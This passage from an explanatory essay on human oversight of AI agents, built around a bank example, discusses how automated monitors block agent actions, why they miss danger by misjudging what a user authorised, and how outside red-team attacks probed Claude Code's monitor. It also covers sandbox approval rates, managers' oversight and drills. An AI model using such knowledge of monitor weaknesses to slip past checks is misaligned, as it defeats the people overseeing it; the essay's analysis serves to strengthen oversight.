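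If the monitor alerts a member of staff and holds the action until she decides, a human can still intervene. If it blocks or allows actions itself, people oversee the monitor instead of each action. Claude Code mostly works the second way. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

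Monitors also have trouble determining what a person has authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its monitor identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. If a customer tells the bank's agent to "sort out" her payments, she may want only a new date, but a monitor could treat her words as consent to a longer and more expensive loan. Anthropic accepts that switching to the monitor is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

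A monitor may also share the agent's blind spots, especially if the same company made both. Outside testing can reveal some of these. Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, attacked Claude Code's monitor with artificial cases designed to find its weaknesses. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, it missed 7 per cent of these attacks, down from 12 per cent. The tests included cases Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement probably wasn't limited to the examples it had been given.

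The bank's assessor would need the same kind of evidence for loan servicing, because a good record on computer commands is weak evidence of how the monitor will handle refunds. Someone other than the seller should measure the monitor's misses and false alarms, and repeat the test when either the monitor or the agent changes. If the certificate claims that people respond to alerts, the assessor should also raise a few unannounced alerts and time the response.

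### How operations managers oversee automated decisions

Hotel and airline managers faced a milder version of this problem before agents arrived, because software was already setting more prices than anyone could read. Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed ten executives in Spain who used AI in airlines, hotels, banking and retail. A hotel chain's software might set a price every day for each combination of hotel, room type, rate and future date. Managers check only the exceptional cases and judge the rest by overall measures, such as revenue per available room, occupancy and customer satisfaction.

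Salgado-Criado distinguishes control, which directly steers a process, from oversight, which checks whether the control is working. On this view, a bank's loan officer who decides every case is part of the lending process, so somebody else has to oversee both her and the software. That person needs the authority to change or withdraw the arrangement. This use of "oversight" is narrower than the AI Act's, but it explains why a bank can add another approver and still have nobody responsible for the whole system.

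The managers agree on goals, attach a measure to each and set limits the system should not cross. They also change goals that turn out to be wrong. One retail chain's software maximised profit margins, but the shops sometimes needed to clear old stock, so staff had to alter the model. A hotel group's software often chose pictures of young women in swimming pools for travel websites. The pictures sold rooms but didn't suit the brand, so the marketing manager had the software adjusted. Someone who approved the pictures one at a time might have found each acceptable.

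A manager can oversee a slow system by watching a dashboard and adjusting the settings by hand, but in a fast one, automatic alarms and containment have to stabilise the system before people redesign it. At the bank, software could suspend all refunds if the hourly total rose to three times its usual level, and a manager could find the cause before resuming them.

The best argument for moving people to this level is that well-chosen limits reduce the number of actions that need judgement. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can act freely without affecting anything outside, and needs approval to go beyond it. According to internal figures OpenAI published for March 2026, the automated reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of requests to leave the sandbox, and the effective approval rate for all actions was 99.93 per cent. These rates imply that only about 8 per cent of actions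 needed a decision. If the bank achieved the same, it would have to review about 1,560 of its 20,000 daily actions, which would take 13 hours at 30 seconds each.

However, the interviews, held in 2023, record how managers describe oversight, not how well it works. Only the bankers said they were responsible for uses the AI Act treats as high-risk, and an overpriced hotel room is much easier to correct than a false report of default. Salgado-Criado warns that as a system proves reliable, managers check it less closely and may come to rely on it too much. None of the managers had left oversight to software alone, mainly because their companies wanted a person to be accountable.

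The certificate would have to cover the managers as well as the people at the screens. The assessor could ask to see each limit, the name of the person who may change it, and a record of what managers did when the system reached it. If the managers have reviewed the dashboard every week for two years and never changed anything, the assessor should find out whether anything went wrong in that time. The managers Salgado-Criado describes made such changes for commercial reasons, so some limits should protect customers even when they reduce the bank's earnings.

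### Refusing to deploy

If a mistake does serious and permanent harm before anyone can react, a person on the loop is only a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure they couldn't prevent. Supporters of refusal would say that the bank should not use the system. Refusal has an advantage over the other responses because it doesn't depend on anyone staying alert or on a monitor detecting something new. It also gives developers a reason to build slower or more easily reversible systems, since they could not sell the others.

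Applied strictly, though, the rule would exclude some good safety devices. An airbag inflates too quickly for a driver to overrule it, and people accept this because manufacturers can test it thoroughly and its task never changes. The case for refusing certification is strongest when the harm is irreversible and nobody can test the automatic safeguards well enough to rely on them. An agent that can use many tools in new combinations is harder to test than an airbag.

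A certifier who took this view would compare how quickly a mistake becomes irreversible with how quickly staff can stop it, and refuse a certificate if staff were too slow and no tested safeguard made up for the delay. Under Green's proposal for institutional review, an agency would have to address the same question before buying the system.

### When the draft standard calls intervention infeasible

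The draft European standard on oversight has a clause called "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". In the table of contents published by DIN, the clause comes under risk management, after clauses on reaction time and on selecting and documenting measures, and is at most about a page long. This order suggests that a provider would first work out how quickly someone must react, then choose the measures and record why none of them allows real-time intervention. The heading also suggests that the drafters do not exclude every system in which a person cannot intervene in real time. It does not show whether an automatic stop could replace a person, or what evidence the provider would need. Gaube and colleagues list what to do when effective oversight is infeasible as an open research question.

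The AI Act is only of limited help. In the European Commission's edition of Article 14, the words "when technically feasible" qualify only the measures built into the system, not the provider's general duty to make effective oversight possible. If the provider instead leaves an oversight measure to the bank, the bank's staff will not react any faster.

The standard will also need to distinguish oversight that is infeasible from oversight that is expensive. The bank could review 20,000 actions by employing 28 reviewers, which would be expensive but technically feasible. A person can't stop a refund that leaves in two seconds, but only because the system was designed that way. If the bank holds refunds for an hour, a person can stop a wrong one, and few customers will mind the wait. An assessor should therefore ask what harm a delay would do before accepting a provider's claim that nobody can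 intervene. That claim would be much more convincing for a system that has to react to fraud as it happens, where a delay might defeat the purpose.

### Measurements that would decide between the responses

The bank could start by checking its own incident records. If 18 of the last 20 harmful actions were types on its approval list, having a person approve those types of action is probably the best use of staff. If most of the harm came from small changes to thousands of accounts, managers who watch the totals would help more.

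To compare people with monitors, the bank should plant the same dangerous actions in both queues and measure what each catches alone and what they catch together. This test needs the same precautions as a test of loan officers with planted errors. Anthropic's testers added almost nothing to what the monitor caught, but they were reviewing routine requests. The bank's three reviewers would have five minutes for each consequential action, so they could add far more.

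An assessor could adapt the test for analysts who watch the totals and use it on the managers. For instance, the assessor could cut refunds to one group of customers by a tenth in a copy of the dashboard and record how many days pass before anyone asks why. If nobody asks, having people watch totals instead of reviewing individual decisions has only made them less likely to notice a problem.

The bank also has to measure how long it takes to stop its agents, from the first harmful action to the last. An unannounced drill with invented accounts would give a reasonable estimate. If stopping them takes four minutes, agents that take 20,000 actions over an eight-hour day will take about 167 more actions in that time. If those are changes to payment dates, the bank can reverse them the same afternoon. If they are reports to a credit agency, the bank should require approval before the agents send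 them, or bar the agents from sending them.
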